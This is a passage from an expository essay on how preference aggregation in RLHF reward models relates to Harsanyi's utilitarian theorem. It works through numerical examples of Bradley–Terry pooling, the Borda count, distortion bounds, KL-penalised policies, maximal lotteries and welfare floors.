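With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum ranks b above a, because b's average utility is 0.4 higher. But the raters pick a about 54 per cent of the time, so the fitted model scores a above b by about 0.14.

The formula's curve flattens out as preferences get stronger. A difference of 2 units moves a rater's probability 0.38 away from one half, while a difference of 4 moves it only 0.48. Each unit of utility therefore counts for 0.19 in the majority and 0.12 in the minority. These weights depend on how strongly each rater feels about the pair being compared, whereas Harsanyi's are the same for every comparison. If the minority valued b over a by 400 units, the fitted model would still rank a above b. *The Sign Estimator* has a similar example, in which 70 per cent of users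 slightly prefer one option and the fitted model scores it higher however much the other 30 per cent would lose.

The curve is nearly straight around one half, so pooled scores get closer to Harsanyi's sum as raters' choices get closer to random. If all the utilities were a tenth as large, raters would pick *a* only 49 per cent of the time, and the fitted lead would be about −0.04, the same as the average difference in utility.

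### Harsanyi's premises and the raters' answers

Harsanyi takes people's utilities from their rankings of lotteries, but raters compare responses that they would get for certain. *The Sign Estimator*, which relies on his theorem, acknowledges this difference in a footnote. Harsanyi's theory measures how strongly Ann prefers one outcome to another by how large a risk she would take to get it, while the Bradley–Terry formula measures it by how often she picks that outcome over the other.

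The share of people who prefer a response may not reflect how strongly they prefer it. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would pick the corrected response in both cases, so the formula treats the two improvements as equally large. Real datasets also rarely contain repeated answers about the same pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that standard fitting still captures some information about the strength of preferences, citing the method's practical success as evidence.

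*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) accepts that someone who picks a response in 75 per cent of contexts may have a weak preference for it, but she may instead have no preference, or be reacting to the wording or to which response came first. The formula converts all of these into differences in utility.

Different people's ratings also lack a common unit of utility. Suppose Ann and Bob care equally about getting accurate answers, but Ann rates responses when she is tired and Bob checks his work. Bob's choices will be more consistent, so the formula will assign him larger differences in utility. Fitting a separate model to each of them doesn't help, because each person's utilities are then measured in units of that person's inconsistency. Harsanyi's theorem can't supply a common unit, since it allows any positive weights.

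Pooling also treats disagreement as noise. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the fitted scores as the utilities of a "mythical user" who best explains everybody's answers. This makes sense if the raters are all judging the same fact and sometimes make mistakes. But when 54 per cent of answers favour a, the total is the same whether the raters are all nearly indifferent or belong to two camps with strong opposing preferences.

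In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' answers but is missing from the reward model's input, including the rater's identity and the standard she applied. They tested whether a model could detect it in a dataset where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Their model predicted a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. The responses explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77 per cent with the harmlessness data alone, and only 53 per cent with both.

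Raters sometimes disagree about facts. Two raters who both want safe medical advice will prefer different answers if they disagree about whether a drug is safe. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that people share the same beliefs, but pooled ratings mix differences in belief with differences in values.

Ex ante Pareto can also fail. Suppose there are three equally large groups of raters, each with a favourite response that is worth 10 to them and nothing to the other groups. A fourth, bland response is worth 3 to everyone. Raters pick the bland response over any favourite about 64 per cent of the time, because two of the three groups prefer it. They split evenly between any two favourites. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these percentages exactly if the bland response scores 0.56 and each favourite scores 0.

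A language model could instead pick one of the three favourites at random. Everyone's expected utility would then be 3.33, so everyone would prefer this lottery to getting the bland response for certain. But the lottery's expected score is 0, so the reward model ranks it lower. A ranking by expected score satisfies the expected utility axioms, so by Harsanyi's theorem it can respect ex ante Pareto only if the scores are a sum of people's utilities with positive weights. In this example, the only weights that reproduce the scores are negative.

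### Borda count

The example with three favourites illustrates a general result. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023 that a reward model fitted to pooled ratings ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the probability that a response beats another chosen at random. Their proof assumes that data is unlimited, that all pairs are compared equally often, and that the model can give any response any score.

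A response's Borda count depends on which other responses raters compare it with. In the 60/40 example, we can add a response c that everyone likes 2 units less than b.

| Response | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average utility | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.59 |
| b | 0 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.67 |
| c | −2 | 2 | −0.4 | 0.24 |

The fitted model now ranks b first, although nobody has changed their mind about a or b. Pooled fitting therefore violates Mongin's assumption that the ranking of two lotteries depends only on people's utilities from those two. The extra response happens to correct the earlier mistake, which a sum of utilities would not have made.

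Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that the ranking fitted to pooled ratings matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from that average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each one (with a mild condition on its shape). But they proved that no method can guarantee this match in general if it uses only the comparisons, without the raters' identities, however many comparisons there are.

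They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college in the United States. The information slightly annoys them but is very valuable to low-income users. Including it would give higher average utility, but training on the pooled ratings teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

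### Reversing a unanimous preference

Pooled fitting respects unanimous preferences between sure responses if every response can have its own score. Reward models can't work that way in practice, because they have to score responses that nobody has rated. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features. They proved that fitting such a model with the Bradley–Terry formula, or with many similar methods, can score response b above response a even when every rater prefers a.

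Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this happens with an example that needs only one rater. The features are detail and accuracy, and the rater gives them weights of 0.1 and 1.

| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Rater's utility | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | about 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 | about −0.01 |

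If the overall size of the fitted weights is limited, nearly all the weight goes to detail, because a differs from b and c mainly in detail. The predictions for the two comparisons involving a are then about as confident as the limit allows, but the model gets the small difference between b and c wrong. Disagreement among raters can have the same effect as this limit, because large weights produce confident predictions, and the fitting method heavily penalises a confident prediction whenever a rater picks the other response.

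Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can still occur with more flexible reward models, including those whose scores are polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks. When scores are weighted sums of features, the problem disappears, under suitable assumptions, if the two items in each compared pair always differ by the same amount and the differences point equally often in every direction. That suggests choosing the pairs more carefully. A large group of raters is rarely unanimous, so the result may matter more when the "voters" are a few principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that a company wants its model to follow.

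Ge and colleagues also show that fitting can violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires the output to match the majority's preference on every pair when some ranking can. Their proposed method, based on counting how many other responses each response beats by majority vote, satisfies both this condition and Pareto for sure responses. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead penalise the fitted model for each unanimous or majority preference it reverses. On a dataset of real people's preferences, this produced 16 per cent fewer reversals than ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting.

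A utilitarian has reason to care about unanimous preferences, but not about following the majority on every pair. In the 60/40 example with only a and b, pairwise majority consistency requires ranking a first, although the sum of utilities is higher for b.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility a method achieves. They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale, and that each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with utilities multiplied by a number β. The larger β is, the more reliably people pick the response they value more.

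If each user provides only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses. Pooled fitting has a worse guarantee, but its distortion never exceeds the square of this number if training can move the language model as far as necessary.

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for pooled fitting |
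|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The lower limit comes from populations in which the comparisons contain no useful information. For example, with β = 5, about 20 per cent of users might value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 80 per cent value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one balance, so every response beats every other response exactly half the time. Average utility is about 0.20 for the special response and 0.08 for any other, a ratio of 2.5, but no method can tell from the data which response is special, even with infinitely many users.

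Several answers from each user could reveal it, because people in the minority would keep picking the same response. Gölz and colleagues show that many reasonable methods, including pooled fitting, still do no better than the lower limit, because they ignore this consistency.

Companies usually also keep the language model close to its original behaviour during training. With that restriction, the worst-case distortion of pooled fitting can grow exponentially with β. If the responses shown together are not drawn independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily large even for a fixed β. These worst-case results don't measure how much utility a typical reward model loses. They also rely on a common zero and unit, which ratings don't provide.

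### Recovering the average when preferences are symmetric

*The Sign Estimator* avoids the impossibility results by assuming that individual utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average, so that deviations above it are as common as equal deviations below it. Under this assumption, the response with the higher average utility wins more than half of the pooled comparisons. The proposed method therefore fits scores that predict the winner of as many comparisons as possible, regardless of how confident each prediction is.

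With only one pair, this method picks the same winner as ordinary fitting. It doesn't help in the 60/40 example, where preferences are lopsided. The average difference there is −0.4, with the majority 2.4 above it and the minority 3.6 below. The method makes a difference when a single scoring formula has to fit many pairs at once.

In general, the method recovers only the order of the average utilities, which is enough to choose a response but not to rank lotteries over responses. If utilities are weighted sums of features, it also recovers the relative sizes of the differences, which is enough to rank lotteries by expected utility. The error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

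The experiments used 200 simulated people, each a language model prompted with a real person's survey answers, and almost 44,000 pairs of responses. The simulated preferences violated the symmetry assumption. With 200,000 comparisons, the new method reduced the angle between the fitted weights and the true average weights from 63 to 41 degrees. The fitted ranking contradicted average utility on about 8 per cent of pairs, down from about 12 per cent.

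### Bringing the data closer to the premises

The most direct remedy would be to ask raters about lotteries. In the example with three responses, someone in the majority would be indifferent between b for certain and an even chance of a or c, which would show that for them b is halfway between the other two. Someone in the minority would be indifferent between c for certain and an even chance of a or b, which would show that for them c is halfway. Neither result relies on raters being inconsistent. But these questions would be harder to answer, and, as Harsanyi acknowledged, people's attitudes to risk may violate the axioms.

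Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. Giving an amount took raters only 6 to 10 per cent longer than saying which response was better. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on the same raters' choices. But Whitfill and Slocum wanted to learn only the developer's preferences. Money is a questionable unit for comparing how strongly different people prefer things, because a rich rater might pay more for nicer wording than a poor one could pay for correct medical advice.

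Dividing each rater's amounts by the standard deviation of that rater's answers removes differences in overall spending. Relative utilitarianism rescales utilities for a similar purpose, giving each person's best option 1 and worst option 0. When only a and b are available, a averages 0.6 and b averages 0.4, so the averages don't reflect the minority's stronger preference. When c is also available, the averages are 0.6 for a, 0.7 for b and 0.2 for c, and b comes first.

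Rescaling therefore depends on the range of options, much as the Borda count does. A company could scale everyone's ratings using a large, fixed set of responses, but whoever chose those responses would be deciding how much each person's preferences count. For instance, adding a response that only one group hates would shrink the differences between that group's rescaled ratings of the other responses.

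Another remedy is to fit a separate model for each person or group and then add up the results. In the 60/40 example, separate models would show a lead of 2 for a in the majority and 4 for b in the minority, and their weighted average would correctly favour b. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues take this approach in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), using Harsanyi's theorem to justify the weighted sum. They also show how to maximise the sum while limiting the harm to any person or group.

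Separate models need far more data from each rater. A rater picks the preferred response 98.2 per cent of the time when its lead is 4 and 99.3 per cent when its lead is 5, so telling the two leads apart could take hundreds of answers about similar pairs. Sorting raters into groups reduces the data needed from each one, but the groups have to be right. In the experiments with simulated people, an algorithm that sorted them into two groups did better than ordinary pooling, but its results got worse with three or five groups. The sign estimator outperformed it throughout without using information about who gave which answer.

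Raters may also exaggerate if they know that stronger preferences count for more. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a voting method that removes this incentive by recording only which response each person prefers for each query. This discards the preference strengths that Harsanyi's sum requires. Pooled fitting still gives raters a reason to misreport, because they can gain by doing so under Borda count.

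A system that knows which groups a user belongs to can give different people different responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) prove in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that one such policy can achieve the best possible worst-case distortion for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the group with the worst result had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under a method that treated everyone alike. This approach doesn't work when people have to share one outcome, as with the villagers who need clean water from a single pipe.

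## From reward scores to a model's behaviour

A reward model's scores don't settle how the language model trained on them should behave. The language model's policy is a lottery over responses, and training amounts to choosing one. Engineers could aim for a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response, but they usually follow a more cautious rule, which depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order.

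### The penalised objective

Training starts from a reference policy π₀, typically a model that has already learned from examples of good answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard objective, which is to find the policy π that maximises

(expected score under π) − λ × KL(π, π₀).

KL(π, π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Engineers choose the positive number λ, which sets the strength of the penalty.

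If r(y) is the score of response y, the solution is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short.

1. Taking logarithms in the formula gives r(y) = λ ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ ln Z.
2. Substitute this for the score in the objective. The reference policy cancels, which leaves λ ln Z − λ × KL(π, π*).
3. Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π = π*.

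The table applies the formula to three responses.

| Reference probabilities | Scores | λ | Resulting probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0, 1, 10 | 1 | third response above 0.999 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0, 1, 2 | 5 | 0.27, 0.33, 0.40 |
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.74, 0.20, 0.06 |

The scores rank the responses in the same order in every row, but the model's behaviour ranges from choosing one response almost every time to choosing almost at random. In the last row, the lowest-scoring response is still the most likely. The order determines only which responses gain the most relative to the reference policy, because the ratio π*(y)/π₀(y) always rises with the score.

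Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ. The scores therefore work like von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, whose zero and unit are arbitrary, except that someone must also choose λ in the same unit. Even at its best, the method in *The Sign Estimator* leaves the unit of the average utilities unknown, so it determines a family of policies, one for each λ, but not which one to use.

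### What the penalty does to unanimity

Suppose everyone's utilities for the three responses are 0, 1 and 2, the same as the scores. The policy in the first row gives everyone an expected utility of 1.58, while always giving the third response would give them 2. But the penalised objective is 1.31 for that policy and only 2 − ln 3, or 0.90, for always giving the third response. If we read the objective as a ranking of lotteries, it violates ex ante Pareto.

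The objective also violates independence. When two responses have equal scores and equal reference probabilities, it ranks an even mixture above either of them because the mixture is closer to the reference policy. Diamond had the same preference about the kidney, but his reason was fairness.

The usual defence of the penalty is that the scores contain errors. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites measurements of how far a reward model's scores diverge from the true rewards as optimisation gets stronger. On this defence, the objective is a rule for acting on an unreliable ranking, and nobody needs to claim that it ranks lotteries by how good they are.

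A weaker penalty does make scoring errors more harmful. In the earlier 60/40 example, the fitted model scored a above b by 0.14, although b had the higher average utility. If the reference policy is equally likely to give either response, the trained model gives response a 54 per cent of the time when λ is 1, 81 per cent when λ is 0.1, and almost always when λ is 0.01.

### Majorities that no score can reproduce

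Sometimes no scores fit the raters' answers. Suppose there are three equally large groups of raters who always pick the response they prefer.

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | a | b | c |
| Second | b | c | a |
| Third | c | a | b |

Suppose two-thirds of raters pick response a over b, two-thirds pick b over c, and two-thirds pick c over a. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, reproducing a two-thirds majority requires the winner's score to exceed the loser's by ln 2, or about 0.69, so the three differences would have to add up to 2.08. But r(a) − r(b), r(b) − r(c) and r(c) − r(a) always add up to zero, so no scores can reproduce all three majorities. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, and the penalised policy is then the same as the reference policy. A model that gave response a 80 per cent of the time before training will continue to do so, although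 two-thirds of raters prefer c to a.

Dong and colleagues study how this problem depends on the features the reward model uses to score responses. Two responses with the same features must get the same score. Dong and colleagues split the loss, meaning how far the model's predictions fall short of the best possible ones, into a part caused by features that fail to distinguish responses and a part caused by majority preferences that no scores can reproduce. Adding features reduces the first part but tends to increase the second, because it reveals more cycles.

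In experiments with simulated raters and with real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. A scoring formula can always ignore extra features, so adding them never makes the best possible fit worse. The higher loss with more features probably came from how the experiments fitted the scores. In the three-response cycle, a model whose features do not distinguish a from c and a model whose features distinguish all three responses both predict 50 per cent. Using fewer features hides the disagreement but does not resolve it.

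Dong and colleagues show that the same two kinds of loss arise in direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The method uses the solution above in reverse. Any policy implies a score of λ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) for each response, and the method fits these implied scores to the raters' answers.

Dong and colleagues also consider repeated training, in which each round refits the scores and then adjusts the policy left by the previous round. If the scores stay fixed at 0, 1 and 2 and λ = 1, a second round raises the probability of the response scoring 2 from 0.67 to 0.87, the same effect as halving the penalty. They prove that when each round also refits the features and scores, the process can settle only once every response the model still gives has the same score. Over ten rounds on simulated data, the total loss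 grew.

### Choosing without a score

A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities over responses, computed directly from the majority margins. The margin of one response over another is the share of raters who pick the first minus the share who pick the second. A lottery is maximal if, when we draw one response from it and one from any other lottery, the expected margin of the first response over the second is zero or more.

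In the cycle, every winning margin is ⅓. Against a lottery with probabilities p(a), p(b) and p(c), always giving c has an expected margin of ⅓ × (p(a) − p(b)), because c beats a and loses to b. No response can have a positive expected margin against a maximal lottery, so p(a) is at most p(b). By the same reasoning, p(b) is at most p(c), and p(c) is at most p(a). The maximal lottery therefore gives each response a probability of one third, whatever the reference policy was.

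Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists. If one response beats every other by majority, the lottery gives it probability 1. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) argues that the method suits language models because raters already provide pairwise comparisons. A language model also samples its responses, so it can carry out a lottery as easily as a fixed choice.

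Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, had already applied the idea to whole policies. They train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts which one raters would pick, so its predictions can form a cycle. They then look for a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy. This is the policy that both players use in the equilibrium of a two-player game where each player picks a policy. Training approaches it by having a model compete against versions of itself.

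Here too, engineers usually add a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The penalty gives the game exactly one equilibrium, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, but it also means the reference policy again influences the result. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models.

These methods still use only how often one response wins, so they don't measure how much better one response is than the other. In the 60/40 example, the maximal lottery always gives a, the response with the lower average utility. The penalised policy with λ = 1 does better by giving b nearly half the time. But maximal lotteries are safer in the worst case, with a guarantee that pooled fitting lacks. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Gölz and colleagues that, with one comparison per rater, no other method has a lower worst-case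 distortion once raters are highly reliable, apart from terms that become negligible. This guarantee still holds with the penalty if the benchmark is the best policy no further from the reference.

### An aggregation theorem without transitivity

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, derive maximal lotteries from axioms. They replace each person's utility function with a function φᵢ(a, b) that measures how strongly person i prefers a to b, with φᵢ(b, a) = −φᵢ(a, b). Person i prefers lottery L to lottery M when the average of φᵢ(a, b) is positive, with a drawn from L and b independently from M. Expected utility theory is the special case in which φᵢ(a, b) = uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b).

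These functions represent all preferences that are continuous, convex and symmetric. Convexity implies, for instance, that if two lotteries are each better than a third, so is any mixture of them. Symmetry is a milder condition on how indifference behaves. Neither transitivity nor independence is among the premises. In their place, Brandl and Brandt use three conditions on how the group's preferences relate to its members':

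- Pareto optimality, which is ex ante Pareto stated for preferences.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's preferences among lotteries over some alternatives depend only on its members' preferences among those same lotteries.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who has which preferences.

Kenneth Arrow showed that the first two conditions lead to dictatorship when the group ranking must be a complete ordering. Brandl and Brandt drop transitivity and prove that, with at least five alternatives and a sufficiently wide range of possible preferences, exactly one rule satisfies all three conditions. This rule, which they call "pairwise utilitarianism", adds up the members' functions with equal weights, and each φᵢ(a, b) can only be 1, 0 or −1. Its best options are the maximal lotteries.

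The conclusion looks like Harsanyi's, but the sum no longer includes strengths of preference, because independence of irrelevant alternatives removes them. People's preferences among lotteries over two alternatives show only which alternative each person likes better. Measuring how strong that preference is requires a third alternative, and the condition rules out using one. For example, suppose one person's utilities for three alternatives are 1, 0 and 0, and another's are ⅓, 1 and 0. The first alternative has a higher total than the second, 1.33 against 1. If the first person's utility for the second alternative rises to ½, its total rises to 1.5 and it overtakes the first, although nobody has changed which of the two they prefer. A sum of utilities therefore violates the condition. Harsanyi's theorem avoids this because it concerns a single list of people's preferences.

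The earlier example with one bland response and three favourites shows the disagreement with Harsanyi. The bland response wins most comparisons with each favourite, so the maximal lottery always gives it, although a random favourite would give everyone a higher expected utility. Pairwise utilitarianism still satisfies Pareto by its own standard, because it assumes that people prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better response. For each person, a random favourite beats the bland response only a third of the time, so everyone counts as preferring the bland one. Anyone who would take a one-in-three chance of a favourite worth 10 over a bland response worth 3 has to reject that assumption.

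The assumption can also give one person cyclic preferences. Suppose she ranks four alternatives a, b, c, d, from best to worst, and considers these lotteries:

- L gives c for certain.
- M gives a with probability 0.4 and d with probability 0.6.
- N gives b with probability 0.6 and d with probability 0.4.

L beats M with probability 0.6, and N beats L with probability 0.6. M beats N whenever M gives a, which has probability 0.4, and loses to N when M gives d and N gives b, which has probability 0.36. So she prefers L to M, M to N and N to L.

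Brandl and Brandt reply that consistent choice doesn't require transitivity. If preferences are continuous and convex, and someone can choose any mixture of the available alternatives, at least one mixture is at least as good as every other. Choosing such mixtures also satisfies property α, adapted to sets of mixtures. In their example, 100 delegates compare four budgets. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. The best mixture is one-sixth A, one-sixth B and two-thirds C, and dropping the unpopular budget D doesn't change it. C has the largest share because B, the only budget that beats it, loses heavily to A.

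They also think an agent with cyclic preferences is harder to exploit than it seems. A series of offers to swap one option for another can exploit the agent only if it never gets to choose from the full set of mixtures. But a lottery has to select a single option, and once the model in our three-group example has drawn a, two-thirds of raters would like it to switch to c. Drawing again would not be an improvement by majority margin, because a new draw has an expected margin of zero against a.

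If Broome is right that "better than" is transitive as a matter of logic, the group relation in this theorem can't be "better than". It can still guide choice, and someone who thinks that A, B and C have a correct ranking may accept the delegates' mixture as a fair way to decide what to do. In that case, the theorem supports a rule for choosing but not a ranking of outcomes.

### Several objectives side by side

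In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), Peter Eckersley argued that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't maximise a single objective function. He started from theorems in population ethics showing that no complete ordering of outcomes respects several strong moral intuitions at once. He suggested using a partial ordering as the objective, or a probability distribution over complete orderings. With a partial ordering, a system still needs a rule for choosing among the maximal options. With a distribution, it can choose by drawing an ordering at random and following it.

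In later work on language models, Halpern and colleagues developed something close to the second suggestion. Their method fits a small collection of reward models that together reproduce how often raters pick each response. In the cycle, three reward models, one for each group, reproduce the two-thirds majorities that no single model could fit. A system can sample from the reward models, show users several answers, or use the model that best matches a particular user.

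In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), Silviu Pitis studied how to combine objectives that differ in patience. Suppose an AI system acts for Ann, who values each year's benefits at 0.9 times the previous year's, and for Bob, who values them at 0.5 times. A plan that initially weights them equally gives benefits three years later a weight of 0.73 for Ann and 0.13 for Bob, a ratio of almost six to one. If the system reconsiders in year three and weights them equally again, it will abandon its plan. Pitis proved, from axioms that include a unanimity condition like Harsanyi's, that no combined reward depending only on the current situation can avoid this in general. His remedy is to track how the weights have shifted, which takes one extra parameter per objective. Critch and Russell's robot also carries its weights forward,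 but its weights change with people's predictions. Since then, work on reward models has mostly evaluated one response at a time, where patience doesn't matter, but the problem returns when an agent serves several people over a long task.

*MaxMin-RLHF*, by Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), presents a method for groups that want different responses. It learns a reward model for each group, then trains a policy to maximise the lowest expected reward among the groups. In the 60/40 example, suppose response *a* is worth 2 to the majority, response *b* is worth 4 to the minority, and all other rewards are 0. The policy then gives *a* two-thirds of the time and *b* one-third, so each group's expected reward is 1.33. Always giving *b* would raise the average across everyone to 1.6 but reduce the majority's reward to 0.

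Like the egalitarian who equalises expected utilities in Myerson's problem, this policy ranks a mixture above both of its possible results. It needs a common zero as well as a common unit. If the minority's utilities were both 1 higher, the policy would give response a with probability 5/6, whereas a sum would rank the responses as before. The policy also needs more than one comparison from each rater, though Halpern and colleagues report that two are enough under mild conditions.

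### Floors on each person's welfare

Wojtowicz and colleagues include this kind of protection in a broader framework. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features and that the model repeatedly chooses between two options. They summarise the model's behaviour as its "impact", a list of how much its choices change each feature on average, compared with choosing at random. A person's welfare is a weighted sum of the numbers in this list, and the lists that a model can achieve form a convex set. Maximising total welfare is then a standard problem in linear optimisation, even with limits on how much anyone may lose.

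Suppose a model must answer two questions, each with two possible answers. On the first question, Ann values the first answer 5 units more than the second, and Bob values it 1 unit less. On the second question, Ann values the first answer 3 units more than the second, and Bob values it 2 units less. The table compares four policies by their total welfare over both questions, relative to choosing answers at random.

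| Policy | First answer to question 1 | First answer to question 2 | Ann's welfare | Bob's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total | 100% | 100% | 4 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Fit pooled ratings | 63% | 54% | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.56 |
| Follow Ann or Bob at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximise the total with nobody below 0 | 100% | 25% | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |

Ordinary training produces the second policy when the reference policy is even and λ = 1. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a model has the same impact as picking a rater at random for each question and copying that rater's answer, including any mistakes. Raters' occasional mistakes help somewhat here, because Ann cares more about both questions and so answers more consistently, which tilts the pooled answers in her favour. If both raters always picked the answer they preferred, the second policy would be the same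 as the third.

The third policy, a random dictatorship, gives nobody a reason to misreport, but it can lose almost all of the achievable welfare in the worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested it on people's choices in four domains and found that it lost the least welfare where majorities were largest. Compared with maximising total welfare, it lost 15.7 per cent in kidney allocation, 26.0 per cent for chatbot responses, 31.0 per cent in distributing donated food, and 41.8 per cent in dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit.

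In the chatbot data, which covered 2,387 people, policies that maximised total welfare, fitted pooled ratings or followed a randomly chosen person all left some people worse off than random choice would have. Setting a floor on each person's welfare prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

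The floor in the fourth policy works by giving Bob extra weight. If his utility counts 1.5 times as much as Ann's, the two answers to the second question tie at 3 units each, and the floor determines how often the model gives each one. But that weight depends on which questions the model is expected to answer. If it had to answer only the first question, the floor would require it to choose at random, and Bob's weight would have to be 5. In Harsanyi's theorem, the weights stay the same when the available options change. The floor therefore needs a justification separate from the theorem, and the designer who sets it also indirectly decides how much each person's utility counts.
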